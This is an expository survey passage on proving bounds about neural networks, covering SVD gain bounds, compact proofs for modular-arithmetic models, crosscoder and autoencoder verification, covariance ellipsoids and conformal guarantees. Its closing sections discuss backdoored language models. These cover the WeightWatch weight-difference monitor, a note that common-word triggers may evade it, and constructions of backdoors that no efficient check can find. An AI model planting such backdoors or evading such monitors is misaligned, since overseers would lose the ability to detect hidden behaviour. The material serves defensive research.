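The largest singular value is still a sound bound on the gain, since ‖f(x)‖ can't exceed σ₁‖v(x)‖ = σ₁‖x‖. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too high by a factor of up to √m. This limit is about 3 for 10 classes and about 224 for 50,000 tokens. The construction doesn't reduce to the ordinary SVD even for a linear function. For the small matrix W, whose singular values are 2.83 and 1.41, the standard choice gives values just above 4 and 2.

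To apply the theorem to trained networks, the paper measures changes from a chosen reference input, so that the function is zero there. It then proves that the gain is finite for MLPs, convolutional networks and fixed-length transformers on bounded inputs by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of their layers. For normalisation with a small constant ε added under the square root, the paper's Lipschitz bound is 2/√ε times the largest scaling weight. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and scaling weights of 1, each normalisation layer multiplies the product by about 632. The product is finite, as the theorem requires, but it can be too large to be useful in practice, as it can for ordinary networks.

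Brown and colleagues also estimate the gains by querying a network on sample inputs. On two small image classifiers they had trained with a known final matrix, the largest ratios in 1,000 samples reached about 64% of that matrix's singular values. Searching for worse inputs by gradient ascent raised this to 97% and 96%. Such estimates approach the true gain from below, so they aren't sound upper bounds. An underestimate can be detected this way only if someone tests an input for which step 4 requires the square root of a negative number. The reported reconstruction errors of around 10⁻¹⁴ don't show that the gains are right because, as Brown and colleagues note, v already contains the network's output, so the reconstruction is exact by construction.

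It is more useful to build the decomposition into the network. Brown and colleagues train classifiers in which all layers but the last form a function g, rescaled so that g(x) always has the same length as x. The last layer is a matrix K, whose largest singular value is a sound bound on the gain of the whole network. A digit classifier of this kind reached 97.45% accuracy, compared with 97.55% for a matching network without the rescaling.

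However, bounding the gain does not make a network robust. The paper's theorem preserves only the distance from zero, although according to its abstract, distances in the final embedding correspond directly to distances between inputs. Suppose g rotates each two-dimensional input x by 1,000·‖x‖ radians. This preserves length and never merges two inputs. Moving the input from (1, 0) to (1.003, 0) rotates the output by another 3 radians, or about 172°, so it points almost the opposite way.

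Measuring the gain from a particular image instead of from zero would give a robustness guarantee for that image, because the gain would then limit how far the output can move from its value there. For the small network at (1, 1), this gain is √10, which gives the exact certified radius of 1.26 found earlier. But the decomposition can't supply the gain, because choosing the singular values requires already knowing a sound bound on it, and finding a tight bound is the original verification problem.

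## Do such proofs extend to MLP layers and learned features?

Researchers have since tried to write compact proofs about networks with MLP layers. The previous section showed that singular directions generally can't pass through a ReLU. The successful proofs avoid this problem by using a pattern across the neurons to replace a long sum with a formula.

### Modular addition as an integral

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It has 512 neurons, and its attention is fixed so that both numbers always get equal weight. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, it answers all 3,481 correctly.

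Earlier work found that such models place numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the model represents the number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/59. This model mainly uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each frequency takes up two dimensions, so the 59 × 512 matrix that connects tokens to neurons is close to rank 8.

Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and have a phase φ, which is their own starting point on the circle. The value entering such a neuron's ReLU is proportional to

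```
cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ) = 2 cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)
```

The factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is the same for all neurons with this frequency. The neuron adds an amount proportional to cos(kc + 2φ) to the logit of each possible answer c, so its output phase is twice its input phase. For frequency 12, this rule fits the trained weights with an R² above 0.99.

The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over a full turn:

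```
∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))
```

Let θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. The integral covers a full turn, so shifting the starting point does not change its value. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ. The integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ is 2/3, so the result is (2/3)·cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

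A finite number of neurons gives only an approximation. With eight evenly spaced phases, the sum for the correct answer should be 0.67 but can be 0.79 or 0.60, depending on a + b. With sixteen phases, it can be 0.69 or 0.65.

### Bounding the integration error

Each neuron acts as a rectangle under the curve, with a width that depends on its weights and a height equal to the function's value at φ. The function's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance t from φ the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2t. Summing these errors over all the rectangles bounds the integration error. A second term in the bound covers neurons whose output phase isn't exactly 2φ.

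Neither term depends on a, b or c, so one pass over the 512 neurons covers every input. Brute force would evaluate all 512 neurons on each of the 3,481 pairs, about 1.8 million evaluations.

Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear and contributes nothing to the integral, so they bounded only the |x|/2 part. The table gives the error for that part as a share of the integral's average size.

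| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error (brute force) | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proven bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The researchers count a bound as non-vacuous if it is below 100%. These bounds meet that criterion, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They have to cover the case where every rectangle's error is in the same direction, whereas neighbouring errors partly cancel. The researchers don't know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently.

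These bounds are too loose to prove that the model adds correctly. Suppose a = b and the four frequencies count equally, each contributing 1.33 to the correct answer's score. The correct answer then scores 3.0 higher than the answer three above it, but the bounds allow errors that change this difference by up to 3.7.

The bound also leaves out several smaller terms, at least one of which matters. The factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the integral formula predicts a weak signal there. The formula explains 86% of the variance in the real logits with this factor and 98% without it. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker response in most neurons at twice their main frequency, which favours the correct answer where the main response is weak. They understand this effect but haven't bounded its error.

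When the analysis was repeated on 151 models, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency in 100 of them. The actual errors were small for 82% of the frequencies these models used, and the median bound for those frequencies was 47% of the trivial bound. The integral therefore seems to be a common but not universal solution.

### Grading rival explanations

Addition modulo 59 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied a harder group in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Its elements are the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine pairs of reorderings.

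Chughtai and colleagues had earlier argued that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues had argued instead that each neuron gives roughly the same value to all reorderings in the same coset, a class such as all those that move object 1 to position 3.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations. Each reordering of three objects can be represented by a 2 × 2 matrix that moves the corners of an equilateral triangle onto one another. Similarly, five objects correspond to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each reordering x has a 4 × 4 matrix ρ(x) that reorders these points.

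The SVD helped to uncover this structure. A neuron's response to x is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of ρ(x), and the weights form another 4 × 4 matrix. These weight matrices turned out to be nearly rank one, so a single pair of singular vectors describes each of them. One vector, a, was the same for all the neurons that use these points. The other was always, up to sign, one of the five points. Each neuron therefore belongs to a pair of points b and b′, and its contribution to the logit of a possible answer z is proportional to

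```
−(b · ρ(z)b′) · ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)
```

The inputs x and y only permute the points, so the sum still runs over all 25 pairs after the points are relabelled. The total then depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the permutation by which z differs from the correct answer. Shifting φ in the integral works the same way.

For example, suppose the five points have components 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 along a. If z is the correct answer with the first two objects swapped, its score is 1 lower than the correct answer's, and if the first and last are swapped instead, its score is 4 lower.

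The proof is a version of the earlier argument about verifying a simpler copy:

1. Build an idealised network that has exactly this structure.
2. Find by how much its correct answer leads the others. The lead is the same for every input, so this takes only one run of the network.
3. For each of the 14,400 input pairs, bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this distance.

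The third step bounds the distance using the lengths of weight and activation vectors, so it doesn't compare all 120 logits. The total work grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force grows with the cube. On average, the proof took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

The certified accuracy averaged 50.4% across the 100 models, but most scored close to either 100% or 0%. The researchers inspected the models and found that the explanation didn't hold in 45 of them, either because *a* varied between neurons or because some pairs of points were missing. The other 55 averaged 91.7%. They account for almost all of the overall average, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%.

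A proof based on cosets certified 0% for every model. Its idealised network gave the correct answer a lead, but the possible distance between the idealised and real networks was much larger than that lead.

All 100 models fit both of the earlier descriptions of individual neurons. Ablation-style tests had not revealed that Wu and colleagues didn't understand some of the models. They discovered this only when they tried and failed to prove bounds. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions such as swapping the two inputs' embeddings or flipping their signs. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53, where the coset explanation can't apply, and accuracy and loss changed in the same directions as in the original experiments.

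As with the transformer that picks the largest number, a low bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. The coset description is correct but limited, and the researchers acknowledge that their method of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

### Why interactions become the error in a crosscoder proof

Both proofs required a lot of mathematical work by hand, and a new task would need a new explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes getting the explanation from a trained dictionary of features instead.

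A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers at once. It turns a network's activations into one list u of feature strengths, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations at each layer l by multiplying u by a matrix Dₗ. A prover can then use the same list throughout the network. Let fₗ be the function that layer l computes and Kₗ its Lipschitz constant. If the reconstruction is off by at most eₗ₋₁ at one layer, then at the next it is off by at most

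```
eₗ = Kₗ eₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖
```

This has the same form as the recursion for low-rank copies, and the second term is again the new error.

Calculating the new error exactly requires running the layer on every input, which a compact proof is supposed to avoid. The proposed shortcut is to compute each feature's effect separately in advance, then add up the effects of the active features. This would be exact for a linear layer.

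Treating features separately is inexact when the layer uses ReLU. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, the neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but treating them separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The difference of 2 arises only because both features are active at once, so the proof has to count their interaction as an error.

The paper's simplest version keeps only each neuron's dominant feature, the one that contributes most to it. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so dropping the other features changes the neuron's output by at most the sum of their absolute contributions. In the example, the proof would keep the 3 and allow an error of up to 2. Each dropped contribution, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights and rescaled so that layers are comparable, measures how strongly two features interact.

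The test used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features, about 20 of them active at a time. On average, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but increased reconstruction error by 25%.

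They also tested how well the model worked when they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron of the second layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10% without the penalty.

A strong penalty reduces performance more than the reconstruction error suggests. One penalty raised the error by only about 20% but halved the performance recovered by the full second-layer reconstruction. Recovery also fell with depth, from more than 90% of the lost performance in the first layer to only 13% in the last. Even an exact proof about the crosscoder would therefore imply little about the model at the last layer.

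Nobody has yet completed such a proof for a whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives non-vacuous bounds for a single MLP layer but predicts that any bound on the full model would be vacuous. It covers attention only partially and doesn't cover layer normalisation. Its measurements also rely on choosing the dominant feature separately for each token at each neuron, which the proof doesn't yet allow. Even a complete proof would bound the loss only on a fixed dataset, because it checks the reconstruction separately for each item.

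### How closely do learned features match the model?

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a verifier to cover a continuous region of activations. They consider sparse autoencoders, which reproduce a layer's activations, and transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers often interpret these networks' features as a description of the model, which is justified only if the networks closely reproduce what the model computes.

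Small changes in wording can alter that description considerably. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing a sentence. Their score was the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced this score to 0.27 in the worst layer. Having a language model rephrase the sentence reduced it to 0.05, or about two shared features out of 20. The effect was smaller for GPT-2's transcoder, whose scores were 0.70 and 0.38.

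The paraphrase may have changed the model's own computation, so these scores don't show that the replacement is unfaithful. To test faithfulness separately, the researchers built a network that runs an MLP layer and its transcoder side by side and subtracts one output from the other. A verifier tries to prove that no coordinate of the difference exceeds δ anywhere in the region. A binary search finds the smallest δ it can prove, while an attack searches for the largest difference that actually occurs. For an autoencoder, the first path passes its input through unchanged.

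On GPT-2, the verifier proved a typical δ below 1 for the autoencoder in layer 1. Paraphrasing changed the model's own activations by similar amounts, so even this error isn't negligible. The gap was much larger in later layers. Loose verification doesn't explain the increase, because the differences found by the attacks also rose with depth. The transcoders generally had larger gaps than the autoencoders, which is unsurprising because imitating an MLP layer is harder than copying an input.

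These guarantees don't cover every paraphrase of the original sentence. Current verifiers can't propagate a region containing the embeddings of all the synonyms through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff instead collected activations from sampled inputs at each layer and used their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The verifier covers every point in that hull, but an untested combination of synonyms might produce activations outside it. For example, if a network maps the inputs 0 and 1 to 0 and the input 0.5 to 2, sampling only 0 and 1 gives a hull that contains just 0 and misses the output 2.

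The researchers then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify. The most successful method passed whole sets of activations through the autoencoder during training and penalised large errors anywhere in the resulting sets. It reduced the proven δ by about 90% and left an average of 13.9 features active, 81% fewer than before. The paper also reports that the error set's volume shrank to about 10⁻⁷⁷⁹ of the original, but this is roughly what a 90% reduction in each of 768 dimensions would produce.

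Low-rank updates, which keep the original weights fixed and train only a low-rank matrix added to them, also worked. This is somewhat surprising because the verifier checks errors in every direction, while each update can change a weight matrix in only a few directions. The result suggests that a few directions accounted for much of the avoidable error. But the updated weight matrices can still have full rank, so it doesn't show that a low-rank autoencoder would be enough.

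The improvement barely carried over to the feature lists. Even after retraining, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the original top 20 features that they stayed in the list throughout the region. The paper's claim to restore an interpretation that safety auditors can act on therefore seems optimistic. Ladner and Althoff attribute the result to the model itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. The score is also hard to interpret for an autoencoder with only 13.9 active features on average, because its top 20 may include inactive ones.

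### Circuits with guarantees

One can also use the model's own components instead of learned features, and look for a small subset, called a circuit, that reproduces the model's behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's. The proof can cover every input in a region with the removed components held at fixed values. It can also cover every value those components could take on a region of inputs, much like the pessimal ablations of Gross and colleagues. In both cases, they combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that a standard verifier can handle. To find a small circuit, they remove components one at a time for as long as the proof succeeds. Continuing until no single component can be removed can take a number of proofs quadratic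 in the number of components, and removing two at once might still work. On standard vision models, the resulting circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than those chosen by sampling, which could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

### Learned features or singular directions?

When a proof uses singular directions, the singular values bound the error on every input. A learned dictionary's reconstruction error on sampled text does not guarantee a bound on other text, so the prover has to run a verifier on each input region of interest.

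Errors also add up less when the directions are perpendicular. Suppose a reconstruction uses 20 directions of length one and gets each strength wrong by 0.1. The total error is 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 if the directions are perpendicular, but it can be as large as 2 if they overlap. A dictionary with more features than dimensions must have overlapping directions, so a prover who uses one has to accept the weaker bound.

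The main attraction of learned features is that few are active at a time. An activation usually has a component along every singular direction, but the crosscoder above represents it with about 20 features. This sparsity helps when checking one input at a time, but much less when checking a region in which the active features can change, since there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to choose 20 features from 1,536.

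Neither kind of direction provides the rule that the modular-addition proof relies on, which is that each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. Yip and colleagues had to find that rule by studying the weights. The proof also depends on where each neuron lies in the plane of the circle for its frequency. The SVD can identify this plane but not a unique pair of axes within it, because the neurons' phases are evenly spread and the plane's two singular values are therefore nearly equal.

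So far, the methods that need the least manual work also give the weakest results for whole networks. An SVD is one standard calculation and a crosscoder can be trained in a few hours, but neither has produced a useful bound for a whole network with MLP layers. Wu and colleagues obtained useful bounds for about half of their models, using an explanation specific to the task. Yip and colleagues suggest automating some of the manual work by approximating each layer with a few Fourier terms, or another low-rank approximation, and combining the results into formulas for the outputs.

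## Can activation covariance define what is to be verified?

To verify sparse autoencoders, Ladner and Althoff had to choose a region of activations, and they used the convex hull of a sample. The sample's mean m and covariance C give a more compact region, an ellipsoid whose axes are the principal components. A prover could then verify only the later layers over this ellipsoid, but it is difficult to show that the activations that matter lie inside it.

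### Bounding the later layers on an ellipsoid

Let qᵢ be the principal components and λᵢ the variances along them. The ellipsoid of radius r contains the activations

```
h = m + r (z₁√λ₁ q₁ + z₂√λ₂ q₂ + …)    with z₁² + z₂² + … ≤ 1
```

so it extends r standard deviations from the mean along each principal component. A linear readout w·h could be the value entering a neuron or the difference between two logits. Its distance from its mean is

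```
w·h − w·m = r (z₁√λ₁ (w·q₁) + z₂√λ₂ (w·q₂) + …)
```

The bracket is the dot product of z with the vector whose entries are √λᵢ(w·qᵢ). Since z has length at most 1, this product can't exceed the length of that vector, and it reaches that length when z points the same way. The squared length is the sum of λᵢ(w·qᵢ)², which equals wᵀCw. Therefore

```
largest value of w·h on the ellipsoid  = w·m + r√(wᵀCw)
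smallest value                         = w·m − r√(wᵀCw)
```

For example, two activations might have mean (10, 4) and a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The variance is then 9 along (0.71, 0.71) and 1 along (0.71, −0.71). If the specification is that the first activation always exceeds the second, then w = (1, −1) and wᵀCw = 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. With r = 3, the difference between the activations ranges from 6 − 4.24 = 1.76 to 10.24, which proves the specification on the ellipsoid. The difference is smallest at (7.88, 6.12).

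If the prover instead lets each activation vary by three of its own standard deviations, or 6.71, the difference can fall to −7.42 and the proof fails. The proof succeeds over the ellipsoid because that region excludes the case where one activation is very high and the other very low.

For nonlinear layers, the formula gives the exact range of every value entering the first ReLU layer, so the prover can compute which neurons can switch between active and inactive. One can also treat z as the input, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball and absorbs the standard deviations into the first weight matrix. Methods for balls, including the product of spectral norms, then apply directly.

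In the small network from earlier sections, the four sample inputs have variance 1/4 along the direction W stretches by 2.83 and variance 1 along the direction it stretches by 1.41. After rescaling, both singular values are 1.41, and the product bound is 1.41 · 1.41 = 2. Moving from the centre to the edge of the ellipsoid therefore changes the output by at most 2r. For the smallest ball containing the ellipsoid, the bound is 4r.

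### Proving that activations stay inside

There are several ways to ensure that activations lie inside the ellipsoid, and they give quite different guarantees.

If the specification covers a set X of inputs, the prover has to show that the earlier layers map all of X into the ellipsoid, which is itself a verification problem. One sound test is to bound how far activations can be from the ellipsoid's center along each principal component, divide each bound by the standard deviation along that component, and check that the squares of the results add up to at most r². In the example, the bounds of 6 along the first component and 2 along the second are each two standard deviations, so the sum is 2² + 2² = 8, which is within the allowed 9.

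If only a finite list of inputs matters, one can run the network on all of them and check each activation, but then one could usually check the outputs directly too.

Another option is to add a check to the deployed system that blocks the answer when any activation lies outside the ellipsoid. The proof then covers every answer the system gives, regardless of who chose the input, but the system may reject legitimate but unusual inputs. In a transformer, the check has to pass at every position in the text because the later layers can use information from all of them.

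The remaining option is to prove that activations lie inside with high probability, which requires assumptions about where the inputs come from.

### What the covariance proves by itself

Chebyshev's inequality is the strongest general guarantee available from a mean and covariance alone. For any distribution, the probability that a readout lies at least r standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/r². Guaranteeing that a readout falls within this range with 99% probability therefore requires r = 10, compared with about 2.6 for a normal distribution.

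The corresponding bound for the whole ellipsoid depends on the number of dimensions, n. When the deviation along each principal component is divided by its standard deviation, each squared result averages 1, so their sum averages n. A non-negative quantity with average n exceeds r² with probability at most n/r². For 99% coverage of a layer with 768 dimensions, this gives r² = 76,800 and r ≈ 277. If the activations were normally distributed, r ≈ 29 would be enough.

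No better bound is possible without further information. A readout that is 0 in 99% of cases and 10 or −10 equally often in the rest has variance 1, so it is ten standard deviations from its mean exactly 1% of the time.

The inequality also uses the true covariance of the distribution, but a prover usually has only an estimate from a sample. Suppose an activation is 1,000 on one in a million inputs and 0 otherwise. Its variance is about 1, but a sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the large value and giving an estimate of zero.

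### Boxes along the principal components

Principal components can also help describe a reachable set that the verifier has already bounded. If the set is a strip of length 2 and width 0.1 along the diagonal, the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes has area 2.2, while a box aligned with the strip's principal components has area 0.2. For a similar rod in three dimensions, the volumes differ by a factor of about 100.

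A verifier can use principal components from a sample as the axes of a bounding box without proving anything about the components themselves. Any set of perpendicular directions gives a sound box if the verifier soundly bounds the reachable set along each of them, and poorly chosen directions only make the box larger. Because ReLU can add new directions, the verifier may need to choose new axes after each layer.

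Verifiers that use zonotopes rely on this idea to keep their sets manageable. They store each zonotope as a centre plus a sum of vectors called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient that ranges from −1 to 1. Each ReLU layer tends to add generators, so the verifier regularly has to replace many of them with a few. Girard's method replaces a group of generators with an axis-aligned box. The PCA method, which needs no sampled data, puts the generators into the columns of a matrix G, computes the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, and aligns the box with them.

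The zonotope with generators (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and (1, 1) has area 1.56. Its axis-aligned bounding box extends 2.9 from the centre in each coordinate and has area 33.6. The eigenvectors of GGᵀ lie along the two diagonals, and a bounding box aligned with them has area 2.3. Its half-widths, 4.10 and 0.14, are the sums of the absolute values of the generators' components along each diagonal.

PCA doesn't always give the smaller box. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the eigenvectors are almost arbitrary, as singular vectors are when their singular values are nearly equal. For example, a box turned by 45° around a square has twice the square's area. A verifier can compute both boxes and use their intersection, which is also sound.

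### Adding a statistical guarantee

Conformal inference derives a probability guarantee from a sample without assuming a particular distribution. If we sort L errors from independent trials, a new error from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 possible ranks. It therefore lies below the ℓ-th smallest of the L errors with probability at least ℓ/(L + 1).

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, combined this with principal components to predict where a noisy physical system can go:

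1. They train small ReLU networks to predict the system's state at each time from its starting state, and use a verifier to bound the networks' outputs over all starting states.
2. They compute the mean and principal components of the prediction errors on the training data.
3. For each trajectory in a fresh sample, they express the errors along these components, divide each by the largest value seen in training, and keep the largest ratio.
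4. Conformal inference gives a limit on that ratio. The limit defines a box along the principal components, which they add to the set from the first step.

They apply PCA to prediction errors here, but the same calculation would work for activations.

| System | State variables | Time steps | Fresh trajectories | Coverage | Allowed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 20,000 | 99.99% | none |
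| Quadcopter reaching a series of goals | 12 | 4,501 | 20,000 | 99.99% | none |
| Car powertrain | 27 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 95% | 4% |

Coverage is the probability that an entire new trajectory stays inside the set. Plots for the hovering quadcopter show tighter sets than those from an earlier method with axis-aligned error boxes. The newer method also benefits from smaller, more precisely verified networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PCA.

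The last column is the largest allowed difference between any event's probability under the error distribution in testing and its probability under the one in deployment. Allowing for this shift requires higher coverage on the test distribution. In the powertrain experiment, this means using the 9,902nd smallest of 10,000 ratios instead of the 9,501st. The guaranteed coverage and the shift can't add up to more than 100%, so a 99.99% guarantee can't hold under a shift of more than 0.01%, however large the sample. All three systems are simulations, including the "real" powertrain, whose noise has 20% more variance than the simulator's.

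Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply a related method to networks that label every pixel of an image, one of which produces 8.3 million logits per image. The researchers sample perturbed versions of an image, use PCA to compress the resulting logits to a small number of dimensions, and form the convex hull of about 4,000 compressed points. A "clipping block" moves any new output to a nearby point of this hull, and conformal inference bounds the error that compression and clipping introduce. The hull plus an error box contains most outputs, and a pixel counts as robust if its label is the same throughout that set.

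| Network | Parameters | Coverage | Average time | Uses PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet (lung X-rays) | 14.8 million | 99.9% | 5.6 min | yes |
| UNet (retina scans) | 5.5 million | 99.9% | 9.8 min | yes |
| BiSeNet (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 99.9% | 18.3 min | yes |
| HRNetV2 (street scenes) | 65.9 million | 99% | 3.5 min | no |

The 99.9% guarantee holds with 99.7% confidence over the choice of samples. The method takes the second-largest of 8,000 errors as its limit, which is too low only if at most one sample falls among the worst 0.1% of perturbations. On average, eight would, and the chance of one or none is about 0.3%.

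On HRNetV2, conformal inference left less than 0.1% of pixels undecided, compared with 5–28% for the better of two methods based on randomised smoothing. But the conformal guarantee covers 99% of perturbations drawn from a uniform distribution, while the smoothing guarantee covers every perturbation within a radius. The smoothing guarantee applies only to a network that averages over added noise.

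As with random testing, an attacker can look for failures that the samples miss. Suppose 100 pixel changes each lie between −1 and 1, and the network fails only when they add up to more than 50. A uniform sample has a probability below 10⁻¹⁶ of causing a failure, but an attacker can cause one by setting every change to 1. Hashemi and colleagues suggest allowing for shifted distributions in future work. That wouldn't cover this attacker, who always submits the same image, because the resulting errors all have one value, and their distribution is therefore as far as possible from any continuous one.

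### Directions the data never use

The covariance is least informative about directions in which the sampled activations don't vary. Suppose an activation h₃ is zero on every sampled input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(100h₃ − 1). The variance along h₃ is zero, so the ellipsoid is flat in that direction and the formula gives a constant output of 0 for the neuron. An unusual input with h₃ = 0.1 makes it output 9, which could easily determine the network's answer. This sensitivity is visible in the weights, since the spectral norm of that layer is at least 100.

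Adding a small constant to every variance gives some protection. With 0.01 added and r = 3, the ellipsoid includes values of h₃ up to 0.3, where the neuron outputs 29, so the prover has to account for that output. The right size for the constant depends on how far inputs can move the activation, which can't be inferred from the covariance.

Networks respond to directions in which their training data barely vary. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers using only low-variance directions. On CIFAR-10, 620 of the 3,072 principal components account for 99% of the variance in the images, so they restricted the attack to the other 2,452. With about four times the pixel change of an ordinary attack, it succeeded about as often. People could still easily recognise the attacked images, and random noise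 of the same size was much less effective.

Their defence removes these directions from the network's input. It projects each image onto a few hundred principal components, adds random noise to the result, reconstructs an image and classifies it. The prediction is the class with the highest average score over many noisy copies. An existing theorem on randomised smoothing guarantees that this prediction stays the same if the projected image moves by less than some radius R. If the columns of U are the retained components, the full guarantee covers every perturbation δ with

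```
‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R
```

This region is a cylinder. A perturbation may be arbitrarily large in the discarded directions because the projection removes it completely.

Unlike the conformal guarantees, this guarantee doesn't depend on where the images come from. The theorem holds for any perpendicular directions, so an unrepresentative training sample would reduce accuracy but not invalidate the guarantee. The only randomness comes from noise that the defender generates, so the defender can choose the confidence level.

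With 450 components, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. The median certified volume was 10¹²⁰² times larger, equivalent to a factor of only about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 dimensions. The radii in the retained directions were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the improvement comes from the discarded directions.

One could insert the same kind of projection between two hidden layers. Directions unused in the sample could no longer affect the output, so the verifier could ignore them. However, one would have to deploy the altered network, and the prover would still have to bound activations in the remaining directions.

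### Monitoring changes in the weights

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary data rarely contain the trigger, so it has little effect on the activation covariance. If the trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs and shifts the activation by a distance D in some direction, it adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance in that direction. For D = 10, it adds 25 when half the inputs contain the trigger, but about 0.1 when one in a thousand does.

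Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, demonstrated the problem on a language model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They applied PCA to the activations from 626 ordinary prompts and some prompts with the trigger. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the ordinary ones when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were 10.

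An alternative, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and computes the SVD of the difference. From each layer it keeps the top 20 output singular vectors of the attention-output matrix and of the second MLP matrix. For each vector, it records the range of cosine similarities with the activations on ordinary text. An input whose similarity to any vector falls outside that vector's range triggers an alarm, and the range expands to include the new value.

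After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next ordinary input sets a new maximum or minimum in a given direction is at most about 2/n, so the false-alarm rate across t directions is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were already below 1% for all the backdoored models.

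The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations for eight of the nine combinations of training method and trigger type, and 66.67% for the other, although the paper's text gives 93% to 100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary text and widen the normal range. Replacing these words greatly improved detection. This suggests that an attacker might evade the monitor by using common words as triggers.

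The monitor was less consistent on models trained to forget certain topics. It flagged 95% of questions about those topics for one model and 36% for another. Applying the SVD to the fine-tuned weights without a base model worked perfectly for some backdoored models and hardly better than chance for others.

WeightWatch detects suspicious inputs but doesn't prove that the rest are safe. In the case study, the direction that separated triggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a backdoor could also lie beyond the twentieth. A proof would have to bound the effect of the dropped singular terms. This is the low-rank error problem with the base model in place of the copy.

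### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Better detection can't solve the problem in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be found efficiently, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Someone with the backdoor's secret key can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer.

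One construction, which works for any classifier, adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. When the signature is valid, this component determines the output. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the modified classifier differs from the original, but someone who inspects the weights might notice the added component.

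The other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. They apply to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure but draws those weights from a slightly different distribution. In the ReLU version, the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that has few non-zero entries.

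The key direction is therefore a principal component of the distribution that the weights come from. Its extra variance must be too small for the SVD of the weights to reveal, like the weak rank-one terms that produced no outlier in a random matrix. Finding such a direction is an instance of sparse PCA, which researchers believe has no efficient solution in the relevant range.

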